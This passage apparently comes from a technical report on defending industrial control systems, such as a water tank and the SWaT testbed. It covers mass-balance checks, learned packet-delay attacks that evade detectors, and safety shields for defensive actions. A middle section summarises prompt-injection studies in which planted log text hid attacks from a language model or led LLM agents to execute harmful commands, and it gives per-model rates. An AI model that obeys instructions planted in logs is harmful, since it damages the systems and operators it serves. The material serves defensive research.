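| Level and inflow | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Level and both flows | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation tests only whether the two flows and the level agree with each other. An attacker who forges all three can choose any values that add up, or replay readings recorded during an uneventful period, because the calculation then contains no true measurement to contradict them. Forging the level and one flow is also enough, provided that the forged values are consistent with the real flow.

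The check is therefore harder to defeat when its measurements come through separate devices. If the level and both flows pass through one PLC, malware on that PLC can falsify all three. A flow meter with its own network link forces the attacker to break into a second device. Evidence from a float switch wired directly to an alarm bell, the pump's electricity use, or a person looking into the tank would be harder still to falsify. A digital twin, a model that predicts how the process should behave, adds little if its only data come from the same compromised PLC.

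Patient attackers can also exploit the tolerance. If the defender starts a new comparison every hour, it accepts a mismatch of up to 0.063 cubic metres each time. Over a day, that could add up to 1.5 cubic metres, or three-quarters of a metre of water depth. Comparing each reading with one from 24 hours earlier reduces the limit only to about half a metre, because a constant 1 per cent error in both meters could cause that much mismatch without an attack. Better meters or occasional dipstick measurements would reduce the limit further.

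The defender can also make a small change to the process and check that the readings respond. For example, it could raise the inflow from 2.5 to 2.7 cubic metres an hour for ten minutes, at a time the attacker can't predict. The level should end up 1.7 centimetres higher than it otherwise would. If the attacker is replaying a recording from the day before, the readings won't show that rise. An attacker who can read the command and calculate its effect could still forge the right response. The test also disturbs the process slightly.

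### Small delays in the *Baiting AI* experiment

An attacker can falsify feedback without changing any values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that only delays messages. Their subject is industrial control, particularly water treatment, and they tested the attacker on a physical rig that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, following a recipe. Commercial Siemens PLCs control the rig, and its network equipment is from Cisco.

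The attacker sits between the PLC and the unit that connects it to the sensors and valves. It uses two policies trained by reinforcement learning. The first chooses when to interfere and for how long, and the second chooses which messages to delay. Their reward gives a weight of 0.55 to disturbing the process and 0.45 to avoiding detection. The team trained the policies in a simulator, so that the attacker's mistakes would not set off real alarms, and then moved them to the rig.

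A delay of 150 milliseconds can still spoil a batch. Suppose a valve delivers 2 litres a second and should close after 10 litres. If the command to close arrives 150 milliseconds late, the tank receives 0.3 litres too much, an error of 3 per cent. The mass-balance check would not detect the error, because the extra liquid did enter the tank and all the readings are true.

Pasikhani and colleagues compared a cautious version of the attacker, with delays of up to 150 milliseconds, and an aggressive one, with delays of up to 400.

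| Effect on the rig | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from set points | 3% | 9% |
| Operating cycles of valves and other actuators | +7.9% | +17.1% |
| Output | −4.1% | −9.8% |

The cautious version also raised the share of defective product by 0.8 percentage points. The number of operating cycles is a proxy for wear, since nobody ran the valves until they broke. If a valve lasts for a fixed number of cycles, one that normally lasts ten years would last about 9.3 years under the cautious attack and 8.5 under the aggressive one. Replacing valves sooner is expensive, but plant staff could easily blame the extra wear on poor maintenance.

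Five kinds of neural network monitored the traffic for attacks. They detected 84 to 99 per cent of the attack periods when a crude attacker delayed packets at random. The table gives their results against the cautious attacker, before and after the team retrained them on that attacker's attacks.

| What the attacker knows about the detectors | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining |
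|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69–70% | 68–71% |
| Their general type, plus a noisy signal when they raise an alarm | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| Everything | 0.1% or less | 5–7% |

The detectors were less useful than the 70 per cent in the top row suggests, because only about 51 per cent of their alarms were correct. If half of the test periods contained an attack, the detectors also raised an alarm in about 68 per cent of the normal periods, so they did barely better than guessing. Retraining raised the share of correct alarms to around 60 per cent, but on the same assumption the detectors would still raise an alarm in nearly half of the normal periods. A defender that acted on these alarms would often restart equipment unnecessarily.

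The paper's detection rates also differ between comparisons. In one, the average detection rate for the cautious attack was 18 per cent, against 41 to 58 per cent for four simpler timing attacks. In another, it was about 6 per cent. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but a learned attacker was clearly harder to detect than one that delayed packets at random.

Pasikhani and colleagues then tried several countermeasures. A combination of three of the networks detected 33 per cent of attack periods, averaged over the different kinds of attack. Adding a detector trained by reinforcement learning, together with retraining on attacks, raised this to 52 per cent, the best result. They report that false alarms stayed under control, but their comparison of countermeasures does not include false-alarm rates.

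The tests did not include detectors based on physical rules, although the paper recommends simple limits in the PLC on how late a response may arrive. In its traffic sample, normal packets mostly arrived within 40 milliseconds of each other, while some gaps during an attack reached 120, which suggests that such limits could work. A learned attacker would probably respond to a strict limit by using shorter delays, but these also do less harm. At 40 milliseconds, the valve in the example would deliver 0.08 litres too much instead of 0.3.

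The attack is more dangerous in processes that mix or dose in batches, where ordinary variation can hide a small delay, than in fast machinery, where a delay of a few milliseconds can be conspicuous. The attacker also worked on three simulated production lines it hadn't trained on, where the cautious version increased operating cycles by 6 to 9 per cent. Because the attacker only interferes with timing, the study provides little evidence of how well the same detectors would recognise forged values.

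### Text that hides an attack from a language model

A language model that reads logs has a further weakness, because outsiders write part of the text. When somebody tries to log in or requests a web page, the system records the username or address they sent, and an attacker can put instructions to the model in that text. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the model treats data as a command.

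In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often misleading text in log entries can hide an attack from a language model. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added misleading text to the malicious ones. GPT-4o mini, a small and old OpenAI model, then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. Subtler text worked much better, particularly text that falsely claimed to come from a security administrator or imitated the log's formatting.

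| Task and type of text | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Suspicious phrases also removed | Answers also limited to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarising, imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommending a response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |

Each percentage is the share of malicious entries for which the attack succeeded. Many have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the difference between 15 and 22 per cent may be due to chance. Across all the tests, the average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent without a defence to 11.8 per cent with fixed choices. Fixed choices limit what the model can write, but only after it has read the false claim. The last two defences are alternatives, each added to the marking of untrusted fields.

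Summaries were the most vulnerable. The model usually left the attack out or described it as routine. It seldom stated that a malicious entry was harmless, so a monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases. If a language model summarised logs this way for a learned policy, the policy would not receive the evidence it needed.

### Provoking the defender into doing the damage

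An attacker may be able to drain the town's tank without controlling its PLC, by repeatedly producing whatever triggers a restart, such as odd commands on the network. Each 40-second restart lowers the level by 10 centimetres, so 20 in a row would take it from 3 metres to the lower limit of 1 metre in a little over 13 minutes. Account lockouts have the same flaw on a smaller scale, because someone who repeatedly enters the wrong password can lock the real user out.

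A belief about the attacker doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier workstation example, two independent traffic spikes raised the probability of an attack from 5 to 57 per cent, and anyone who can send traffic to that workstation can cause two spikes. Resetting the workstation is the wrong response if the attacker wants it to go offline, even when the defender is right that there is an attacker.

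Requiring two detectors to agree before the defender restarts the PLC makes it harder for an attacker to provoke a restart but easier to hide an attack. The attacker has to trigger both alarms to provoke a restart, but silence only one to prevent it. If either alarm is enough, the reverse is true. A sensible compromise is to let either alarm prompt a harmless response, such as notifying the operators and taking extra readings, and to require both for a restart.

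Experiments have shown that attackers can use false telemetry, such as logs and performance measurements, to make language-model agents that manage computer systems take harmful actions intended as fixes. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* with agents that diagnose faults from telemetry and then fix them. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, gives the example of an agent replacing an installed program with an older version that has a known security hole. The agent makes the change with its own permissions, so the attacker never modifies the program directly.

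According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), attackers planted text in the agents' telemetry by sending crafted requests. A filter that cleaned the telemetry using its known structure blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. In an industrial process, such a filter would solve only part of the problem, because a forged water level of 3.00 metres has the same structure as a real one.

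*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 with logs from cloud computing services. In 32 of the test cases, the log contained a harmful command presented as the fix for an error. Each model tried every case five times, with tools that appeared to run commands while the test software intercepted them. The table shows how often each model issued the planted command word for word, first under instructions that allowed it to fix problems and then under instructions only to report them.

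| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to report | Noticed the planted command when allowed to fix problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

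Telling the models only to report nearly eliminated the problem for seven of the eight, but a model that only reports is no longer an autonomous defender. How the attack was disguised also mattered. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but issued a different planted command in all five when the command was attributed in the log to an official-looking procedure number.

Claude Sonnet never copied a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4 per cent of the attack trials, compared with none in 50 trials on harmless logs. The planted text therefore seems to have influenced it indirectly. Claude Opus issued dangerous commands in 15.6 per cent of the attack trials, and more than half of those cases involved the planted command. But it also issued dangerous commands in 18 per cent of the harmless trials, and Llama did so in 44 per cent. Some of the harmless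 logs described repairs that were already complete, and a defender that repeats old repairs is unsafe even if nobody attacks it. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and describes the method as brittle, so these rates are approximate.

Noticing an attack didn't always prevent a bad action. Gemini once recognised that a command was suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

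Commercial filters provided almost no protection. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, while Amazon's doesn't inspect the data that tools return to a model. A free filter from ProtectAI detected one attack and raised one false alarm. The filters recognised the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text. Checking the commands a model issues worked better than checking what it reads, though it also missed some. Shah recommends approving read-only commands automatically, asking a person about changes, and blocking the most dangerous commands.

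*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for network gateways that restricts the model further. Language models can only propose responses from a fixed list of ten, such as separating parts of a network or blocking a sender. An ordinary program makes the final choice and rejects combinations that conflict or need too much computing power. Planted text can't add a command to the list, and the program never activated conflicting responses in the paper's tests.

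The list of permitted responses doesn't stop the defender from using one at the wrong time. The tank defender's list would have to include restarting the PLC, because a restart is sometimes the right response, but a forged alarm could make the model propose one when it isn't. To reject that proposal, the program that makes the final choice needs evidence the attacker didn't supply, such as a flow reading that reaches it without passing through the PLC or the logs.

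## Choosing and screening defensive actions for their effect on the process

A defender can be right about an attack and still choose a response that harms the process. It therefore has to estimate how each response would affect the process at that moment and compare this with the harm from the attack.

### What each response costs the process

The table lists the usual responses and their likely effects at the waterworks. The durations are illustrative.

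| Response | What the process loses | For how long | Can the defender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a sender's traffic | Legitimate commands and requests from that address | Until the rule expires | Yes, in seconds |
| Isolate a network segment | Every reading and command that crosses the boundary | Until reconnection | Yes, if the defender can still reach the switch |
| Reset a display host | One of the operators' views of the plant | Minutes | No, it has to finish |
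| Reset a PLC | Control of the inlet, and the level reading | 40 seconds | No, it has to finish |
| Change network addresses | Messages in transit | Milliseconds to seconds | Yes, but lost messages stay lost |
| Shut down | Whatever the process supplies | Hours | Only by a full restart |

Undoing a defensive action on the network doesn't undo its effects on the process. A defender can remove a blocking rule in seconds, but if the rule stopped a command to close a tank's inlet, the extra water is already in the tank.

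Blocking a sender is the mildest response in the table, and the harm it does depends on who else uses the address. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a detector that runs inside the PLCs of a simulated oil terminal. If one address floods a PLC with traffic or repeatedly injects commands, the PLC drops everything from that address. The design assumes that the attacker has already taken over a trusted machine at the supervisory level, so the blocked address may well belong to an operator's display. Operators would lose their readings, because the PLC would drop the display's requests for them. A narrower rule could block commands that change settings and let requests for readings through.

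The effect of isolating a segment depends on whether a control loop crosses the boundary. If the level sensor, the PLC and the inlet valve are all on the same side, the tank keeps filling normally. Suppose instead that a pumping station across town fills the tank and relies on the tank's level reading. The station delivers 80 litres a second and the town draws 50. If the defender cuts the link while the pump is on, and the pump keeps following its last command, the level rises by 1.5 millimetres a second and goes from 3 metres to the upper limit of 4 metres in about 11 minutes.

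Resetting a display host leaves the PLC running but removes one of the ways operators can monitor it. Resetting several machines at once can therefore do more harm than resetting them in turn. For example, Le and Stadler's defender can reset every supervisory host and PLC at once, which would leave both tanks uncontrolled and the operators unable to monitor either one.

For a PLC, the designer can calculate when a reset is safe. Physical processes have inertia, so even an attacker with full control needs time to push one into an unsafe state. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) calls this time the safe operational window. At 3 metres, with the inlet shut and the town drawing water, the tank takes 800 seconds to reach its lower limit, so a 40-second restart finishes well before then. At 1.05 metres, the window is only 20 seconds, so the defender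 needs another response.

### Why a shutdown can be unsafe

For the tank, a shutdown means closing the inlet. This prevents an overflow, but the town keeps drawing water, so a long shutdown takes the tank below its safe range. A defender that shuts down by default when unsure can therefore make the tank unsafe, even though many machines are safest when they stop.

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, give two examples in which the standard emergency response creates a new hazard. A factory robot that stops abruptly while carrying a workpiece may drop it. In a chemical plant, operators normally respond to an overheating reactor by adding coolant and venting gas to a scrubber that neutralises the gas. If the reactor is already producing more gas than usual, venting can overload the scrubber and release toxic gas.

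A correct response can also come too late. In one of the water tank examples, the level is 96 and rising by 1.5 a second, and the tank overflows at 100. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and by then the level would reach 100.5, so the tank overflows even though the operator closed the right valve.

Abbas and colleagues built a program that searches for such cases using software copies of a plant's PLCs. Across three testbeds it produced 517 valid attack scenarios, and in 392 of them the process could no longer recover safely by the time the attack was detected. In 170 of those, the recovery procedure would have caused further hazards. These proportions don't show how common the problem is in ordinary attacks, because the program was designed to find it. But engineers at a real fertiliser plant confirmed one such weakness that the program had found there.

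A designer can use the same reasoning to write a condition for each response in the catalogue, including shutdown. The condition for closing the tank's inlet might be that the water level is high enough to supply the town until operators can reopen the inlet. If reopening takes 20 minutes, the town uses 60 cubic metres and the level falls by 3 metres. The tank's safe range is 3 metres deep, so closing the inlet for that long is safe only when the tank is full.

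### When responding costs more than the attack

A physically safe response may still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) shows that this can happen even if the defender always knows whether there is an attack.

In his model, a system is operating normally, under attack, or in a state of security failure. In each period the defender can wait, use a countermeasure that might stop the attack, or reset the system. Let *a* be the probability that an attack begins in a normal period, *f* the probability that a current attack causes a failure, and *d* the probability that the countermeasure stops it. A period under attack costs *c*, the countermeasure costs a further *m* per period, and a reset costs *r*. If a reset always works, the average cost per period of each policy is:

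- wait during the attack and reset after a failure: *a*(*c* + *fr*) / (*a* + *f* + *af*)
- use the countermeasure during the attack and reset after a failure: *a*[*m* + (1 − *d*)(*c* + *fr*)] / [*a* + *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*(1 + *a*)]
- reset as soon as an attack begins: *ar* / (1 + *a*)

Suppose *a* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, with *c* = 0.5, *m* = 5 and *r* = 10. Waiting then costs least, at 0.78 per period, compared with 0.88 for the countermeasure and 0.91 for an immediate reset. The countermeasure stops half of the attacks in each period, but each period of using it costs ten times as much as a period of attack. If *m* were 2 instead of 5, the countermeasure would cost 0.46 and be the best choice.

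The speed of the attack does not affect whether waiting is better than resetting immediately. Waiting incurs a penalty of 0.5 per period, which is less than the 0.91 average for immediate resets, so it is worth postponing the reset for any length of time. Part of this advantage comes from the model's simplifying assumption that no new attack can begin while another is in progress, which means that tolerating a slow attack also keeps other attackers away.

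The result also depends heavily on assuming that a reset repairs everything, but resetting the PLC doesn't refill the tank or dry out a flooded pump room. Kreidl also analyses resets that sometimes fail to repair the damage. With the values of *a* and *f* above, an immediate reset is better than waiting, whatever the costs in the model, if a reset after a failure works less than two-thirds of the time. If a failure would be catastrophic and a reset might not repair it, the best policy is to reset as soon as an attack begins.

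A journal rejected the manuscript in 2010 because its reviewers found the model too simple to be much practical use, and Kreidl describes the version he posted in 2025 as essentially unreviewed. The formulas are easy to check, so the doubt is how closely the model resembles a real plant. The model still gives a useful reason to include "do nothing" among the defender's options and to compare its cost with that of the others.

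### How BALLAST screens address changes

A condition such as "restart only above 1.10 metres" is enough for a single tank with one slow response. Conditions are harder to write for a defensive action that affects several processes at once, such as changing network addresses.

Attackers often begin by scanning a network to learn each machine's address. Addresses in industrial networks seldom change, so this information stays useful. Moving target defence changes the addresses repeatedly, but each change can delay or lose messages between PLCs and the equipment they control.

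*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) puts a digital twin between the software that proposes address changes and the network. It models the process on SWaT, a water treatment testbed. The PLCs keep their real addresses, and network switches translate them into temporary ones from a pool of 32. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses how to shuffle the temporary addresses and how long to wait between changes, from 2 to 10 minutes.

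The twin is a neural network trained on five days of normal SWaT data. It uses the last 50 seconds of readings to forecast the next 10 seconds, and its training penalised forecasts in which water appeared from nowhere or vanished. A shield then checks whether the forecast keeps two tank levels and the water's pH (acidity) within their safe operating ranges.

The shield leaves a margin for forecasting errors and for the disturbance from the address change. The safe range for pH is 6.75 to 7.25, but the shield allows an address change only if the forecast pH stays between about 6.82 and 7.18. It also rejects forecasts of behavior that the pumps and valves couldn't physically produce, and changes that would take more than 50 milliseconds to install. After a rejection, the addresses stay as they are until the next decision, so the fallback doesn't disturb the process.

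BALLAST also changes addresses gradually. New connections use the new addresses at once, while the old addresses remain valid for another 16 milliseconds, about twice the time a slow request and its reply take. Messages already on their way can therefore still arrive.

### Results in the simulated plant

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested BALLAST on an emulated network connected to a simulator of SWaT. They built the simulator from physical equations and equipment data, separately from the twin, so that the twin's forecasts weren't tested against a copy of the twin. They tested each method in 50 runs of 30 minutes each. They counted a violation when a reading was outside its safe range in two consecutive one-second samples.

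| Method | Packets lost | Tracking error | pH violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.00% | 0.042 | 0 |
| Blind changes every 60 seconds | 12.30% | 1.920 | 16 |
| RL-MTD, an earlier learned method | 5.90% | 0.920 | 5 |
| BALLAST | 0.08% | 0.048 | 0 |

Blind changes made tracking error, the mean squared distance from the pH set point, about 46 times as large as with no defence, while BALLAST kept it nearly unchanged. Although there were zero violations in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent of runs.

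The tracking errors are hard to reconcile with the violation counts. If the error is in pH units, RL-MTD's 0.920 means the pH was typically almost 1 away from the set point, yet the safe range extends only 0.25 to either side. RL-MTD should then have broken the limit in nearly every run, but it did so in five. Expressing the error as a share of the safe range doesn't resolve the mismatch. The figures are probably best treated as a ranking of the methods.

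RL-MTD is also a fairly weak baseline. Its designers developed it for small networked devices, and Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues rebuilt it for the simulated plant with its original settings. A simpler method, which changes addresses only when traffic looks unusual, had a tracking error of 0.120 and one violation. BALLAST's error was 2.5 times smaller than this method's and 19 times smaller than RL-MTD's.

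### Why timing matters more than size

The PLCs at SWaT have a scan cycle of 500 milliseconds. If a command arrives too late for one cycle, the equipment keeps its current setting until the next. The delay usually makes no difference because most commands repeat that setting, but it matters when a pump or valve is about to switch.

Suppose a dosing pump adds 20 millilitres of acid a second. If the network loses a command that tells the pump to keep running, nothing changes. But if it loses a command to stop, the pump runs for another half-second and adds 10 millilitres too much acid, which pushes the pH away from its set point.

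Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues removed parts of BALLAST one at a time, and the results support this explanation.

| Version | Packets lost | Tracking error | Violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.08% | 0.048 | 0 |
| Abrupt address changes | 11.30% | 0.055 | 0 |
| No shield | 7.20% | 1.250 | 8 |
| Twin trained without the water-balance penalty | 0.12% | 0.180 | 2 |

When addresses changed abruptly, BALLAST lost almost twice as many packets as RL-MTD, but its tracking error was about 17 times smaller and it had no violations. The shield allowed changes only when the process could tolerate a disturbance. The number of changes doesn't explain the difference, because a method that changed addresses at random intervals had 18 violations with 21.8 changes an hour, slightly fewer than BALLAST's 22.5.

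Removing the shield also removed the penalty for unsafe proposals, so the policy learned to shuffle addresses more aggressively. The eight violations therefore reflect this change in the policy as well as the missing check.

These results support the shield more clearly than the twin's forecast. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that an address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while the tanks respond over minutes. A rule that checks whether the process is currently close to its set point might therefore work almost as well as a ten-second forecast. They didn't test such a rule, nor did they test the shield with a random schedule instead of a learned policy. An operator should probably try the simple rule before building a twin.

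### What the shield costs in deterrence

When the shield rejects an address change, the address stays the same and is easier to find. To measure how much easier, the team ran a scan that sent two probes a second for half an hour.

| Method | Probes that reached a machine | Time to find all the machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5% | 12 seconds |
| Blind changes every 60 seconds | 35.2% | 145 seconds |
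| RL-MTD | 12.4% | 311 seconds |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 296 seconds |

BALLAST was slightly worse than RL-MTD at hindering the scan, by 2.4 percentage points and 15 seconds, but it mistakenly blocked far fewer legitimate messages. Comparing BALLAST with an unshielded version of itself better isolates how much the shield weakens the defense. The shield reduced the unpredictability of the addresses from 4.1 to 3.5 bits, roughly equivalent to choosing among 11 addresses instead of 17. Judging by the policy's rewards, the shield rejected about one in ten proposed changes.

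This is a small sacrifice to avoid violations, but the benefit is also limited. Even with BALLAST, the attacker found every machine in about five minutes. The address changes alone cause little of this delay, since an unhindered scan covers all 32 addresses in 16 seconds. BALLAST also slows and then blocks senders that probe unused addresses. It doesn't protect against someone who already controls an engineering workstation and knows the PLC's real address.

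### When the twin is wrong

A shield that relies on a twin is only as reliable as the twin's forecasts. An attacker can try to corrupt those forecasts by altering the historian data used to retrain the twin. When Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues altered 10 per cent of these records, the poisoned twin approved an unsafe address change in 78.5 per cent of trials.

An independent check on the water balance reduced this to 12.1 per cent, or about one success in eight attempts, which is still a high rate for an attacker who can keep trying. If the twin and the sensors agree but the flows don't match the change in the tank's volume, the check treats the readings as false. If the twin suddenly disagrees with the sensors but the flows do match, it treats the twin as faulty. In both cases BALLAST keeps the current addresses and alerts an operator. As with any water-balance check, an attacker can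 still defeat it by forging readings and commands that are consistent with each other.

The twin can also become inaccurate as equipment wears. When the twin's pump efficiency was 10 per cent lower than the simulated plant's, BALLAST had one violation in 50 runs. With several such mismatches at once, it had five, as many as RL-MTD. The shield also rejected more changes, so the plant was both less safe and less well defended. A rising rejection rate could therefore serve as a maintenance warning.

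All these results come from emulation, and real switches may be a bigger obstacle than the twin. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite an earlier study of six commercial switches. Two became extremely slow at installing new rules when an old, low-priority rule was present, an arrangement BALLAST needs for its gradual changes. Three confirmed new rules before applying them: one by up to 400 milliseconds, another by up to 22 seconds in rare cases, and the third by minutes, with no upper limit. A change the shield approves for a calm period might therefore take effect while a valve is moving. As with the PLC's restart receipt, the defender would need to check that the change had taken effect, for instance by sending a test message to the new address.

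### Checking a language model's proposals against a forecast

Address changes come from a short list. A language model can propose a much wider range of actions, including some that make no physical sense, so its proposals need checking at least as much as a learned policy's do.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecasting model to test a language model's proposals before any is carried out. Google's TimesFM, a general-purpose time-series model, predicts the level of a SWaT tank for the next 24 time steps. If the predicted peak is 1,000 millimetres or more, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.

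The system then adjusts the forecast with a formula. For a plan to drain 20 millimetres per step for 5 steps, it subtracts 20 from the first predicted level, 40 from the second, and so on, up to 100 from the fifth and every later level. It chooses the plan with the lowest predicted peak, or does nothing if no plan lowers the peak.

This check can catch a plan that would fill the tank instead of draining it, a mistake the language model sometimes made, according to Gopali and colleagues. It is much weaker than it seems, because TimesFM never forecasts the action's effect. The formula assumes that every drain works exactly as ordered, so any plan with a negative number lowers the forecast. The selection rule also has no lower limit on the level. The permitted settings include draining 60 millimetres per step for 50 steps, 3 metres in total, although a level of 1 metre already counts as critically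 high.

The system prevented a breach in 5 of 15 trials. When the team replaced TimesFM with smaller neural networks, the system prevented 4 breaches with an LSTM and 2 with a TCN. A "breach" here is a forecast above the limit, not an overflow in a plant or simulator, and the three models forecast different numbers of breaches from the same attack patterns.

| Forecasting model | Trials with a predicted breach | Breaches prevented, according to the forecast |
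|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

The LSTM version dealt with every breach it predicted, while the TimesFM version failed in three of eight. In one trial TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,119 millimetres and the other two models predicted about 960. Without a simulated tank to show the real outcome, we can't tell which forecast was right. Even with one, a difference of one breach in 15 trials would be too small to rank the systems.

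*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding check, though it deals with recovery from equipment faults rather than attacks. Its language models also propose plans, but the system tests each plan in a simulation of the plant. Ordinary software checks the result against the operating limits and the interlocks, which are separate rules that prevent dangerous states. If a plan fails, the language model can try again. If no plan passes within a set time, a safety system takes over.

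They tested this in simulation on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor, where small language models produced valid plans quickly enough for each process. Unlike a formula that assumes success, a simulation can show that a plan would empty a tank or open two valves that should never be open together. The simulation still needs an accurate model of the plant, and the safety system needs a fallback that is safe in the state the plant has reached by then. For example, closing the tank's inlet would be the right fallback when the level is 3.9 metres, but not when it is 1.05 metres.

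## Checking whether the defender's actions set off further alarms

A shield that checks each action separately can approve a harmful series of them. Suppose each restart of the tank's PLC lowers the level by 0.10 metres, and the shield allows a restart whenever the level is at least 1.10 metres. Starting from 3 metres, it would approve 20 restarts in a row, and the last would leave the tank at its lower limit of 1 metre. If each restart caused the alarm that led to the next, a single false alarm could start the whole series.

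Unlike the swings that delay causes, alarms set off by the defender's own actions can occur even when every reading arrives instantly, because those actions affect what the defender measures next.

### How one error leads to the next

Some of the defender's actions produce what looks like evidence of an attack. Restarting a PLC does this twice, because the PLC goes silent during the restart and then a burst of commands refills the tank.

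Isolating a machine removes the readings that could show it is clean. Suppose two traffic spikes, both caused by a backup, lead the defender to estimate a 57 per cent probability that a workstation is under attack. It isolates the workstation and receives no more readings from it. If the defender's model gives a clean machine a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in each 30-second period, the estimated probability that the workstation is clean falls from 43 per cent to about 4 per cent after an hour. The defender now puts the probability of an attack at 96 per cent, although it has received no evidence since the second spike, and it has no reason to reconnect the machine.

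Removing a machine also shifts its work onto the others. Suppose five pumps supply a town that needs 100 litres a second, and each can deliver at most 30. The defender isolates any pump that behaves unusually, including one running at full capacity.

| Pumps left | Each delivers (litres a second) | Town receives (litres a second) | Pumps that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
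| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 2 |

The town wouldn't notice the first false alarm. After a second, the three remaining pumps would run at full capacity, and the defender would isolate them too.

Retraining can entrench an error over months. Suppose a defender restarts the PLC at every alarm and records each alarm as a real attack because the alarm stopped after the restart, although a false alarm would usually have stopped anyway. The detector in the earlier example raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of intervals, so the defender would record about 86 attacks in the 86,400 intervals of a 30-day month. If engineers use these records to update the defender's prior, the prior rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and the defender's estimate of the probability of an attack after a single alarm rises from 0.9 to 49 per cent. More than 99 per cent of alarms are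 still false, but the defender's records now seem to justify restarting.

### Alarm gain

The alarm gain, *g*, is the average number of further actions that one defensive action causes by setting off alarms.

One false alarm triggers one action. That action causes *g* more on average, those cause *g*² more, and so on, so the average total is

*S* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *g* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *gS* = 1 and

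*S* = 1/(1 − *g*)

provided that *g* is less than 1. The table applies this to a defender with three false alarms a day. The last column assumes that each restart causes either one further restart or none, and that the restarts follow each other too closely for the tank to refill.

| Alarm gain | Average restarts per false alarm | Restarts per day | Chance that a false alarm leads to at least 20 restarts |
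|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60 | 38% |

At a gain of 0.5, a chain long enough to take the tank to its lower limit would occur less than once in 400 years, but at 0.9 one would occur every two or three days. An engineer who looks only at the average might accept ten restarts per false alarm, since they lower the tank by only a metre, without realising that one false alarm in seven leads to 20 or more.

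A small increase in the gain matters most when the gain is already close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the number of actions by 11 per cent, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the number. A software update that makes restarts slightly noisier could therefore have little effect at one plant and a severe effect at another.

At a gain of 1 or more, each action triggers at least one more on average, and the series has no finite total. Individual chains can still end early by chance. If the number of new actions per action varies randomly around an average of 1.2 (following a Poisson distribution), about 69 per cent of the chains started by false alarms die out. The rest continue until the defender has nothing left to restart or a person stops it. In a test with three false alarms, all three chains would die out about one time in three, and the test would miss the danger.

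### Estimating the gain from logs

A log of the defender's actions gives a first estimate of the gain. Each action either starts a new chain or follows from an earlier action, so the gain is roughly the share of actions that follow from an earlier one.

Suppose a 60-day log contains 300 alarm-triggered restarts. In 165 cases there was no other restart in the previous ten minutes, so these probably started new chains. The other 135 came soon after an earlier restart, which gives

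*g* ≈ 135/300 = 0.45

Some of the 135 would have happened anyway. The ten-minute windows after the restarts cover at most 3,000 of the log's 86,400 minutes. In the remaining 83,400 minutes, the 165 new chains started at a rate of about 0.002 a minute, so about six would fall inside the windows by coincidence. Counting those six as new chains instead gives 129/300, or 0.43. A false alarm at this plant therefore leads to about 1.75 restarts on average.

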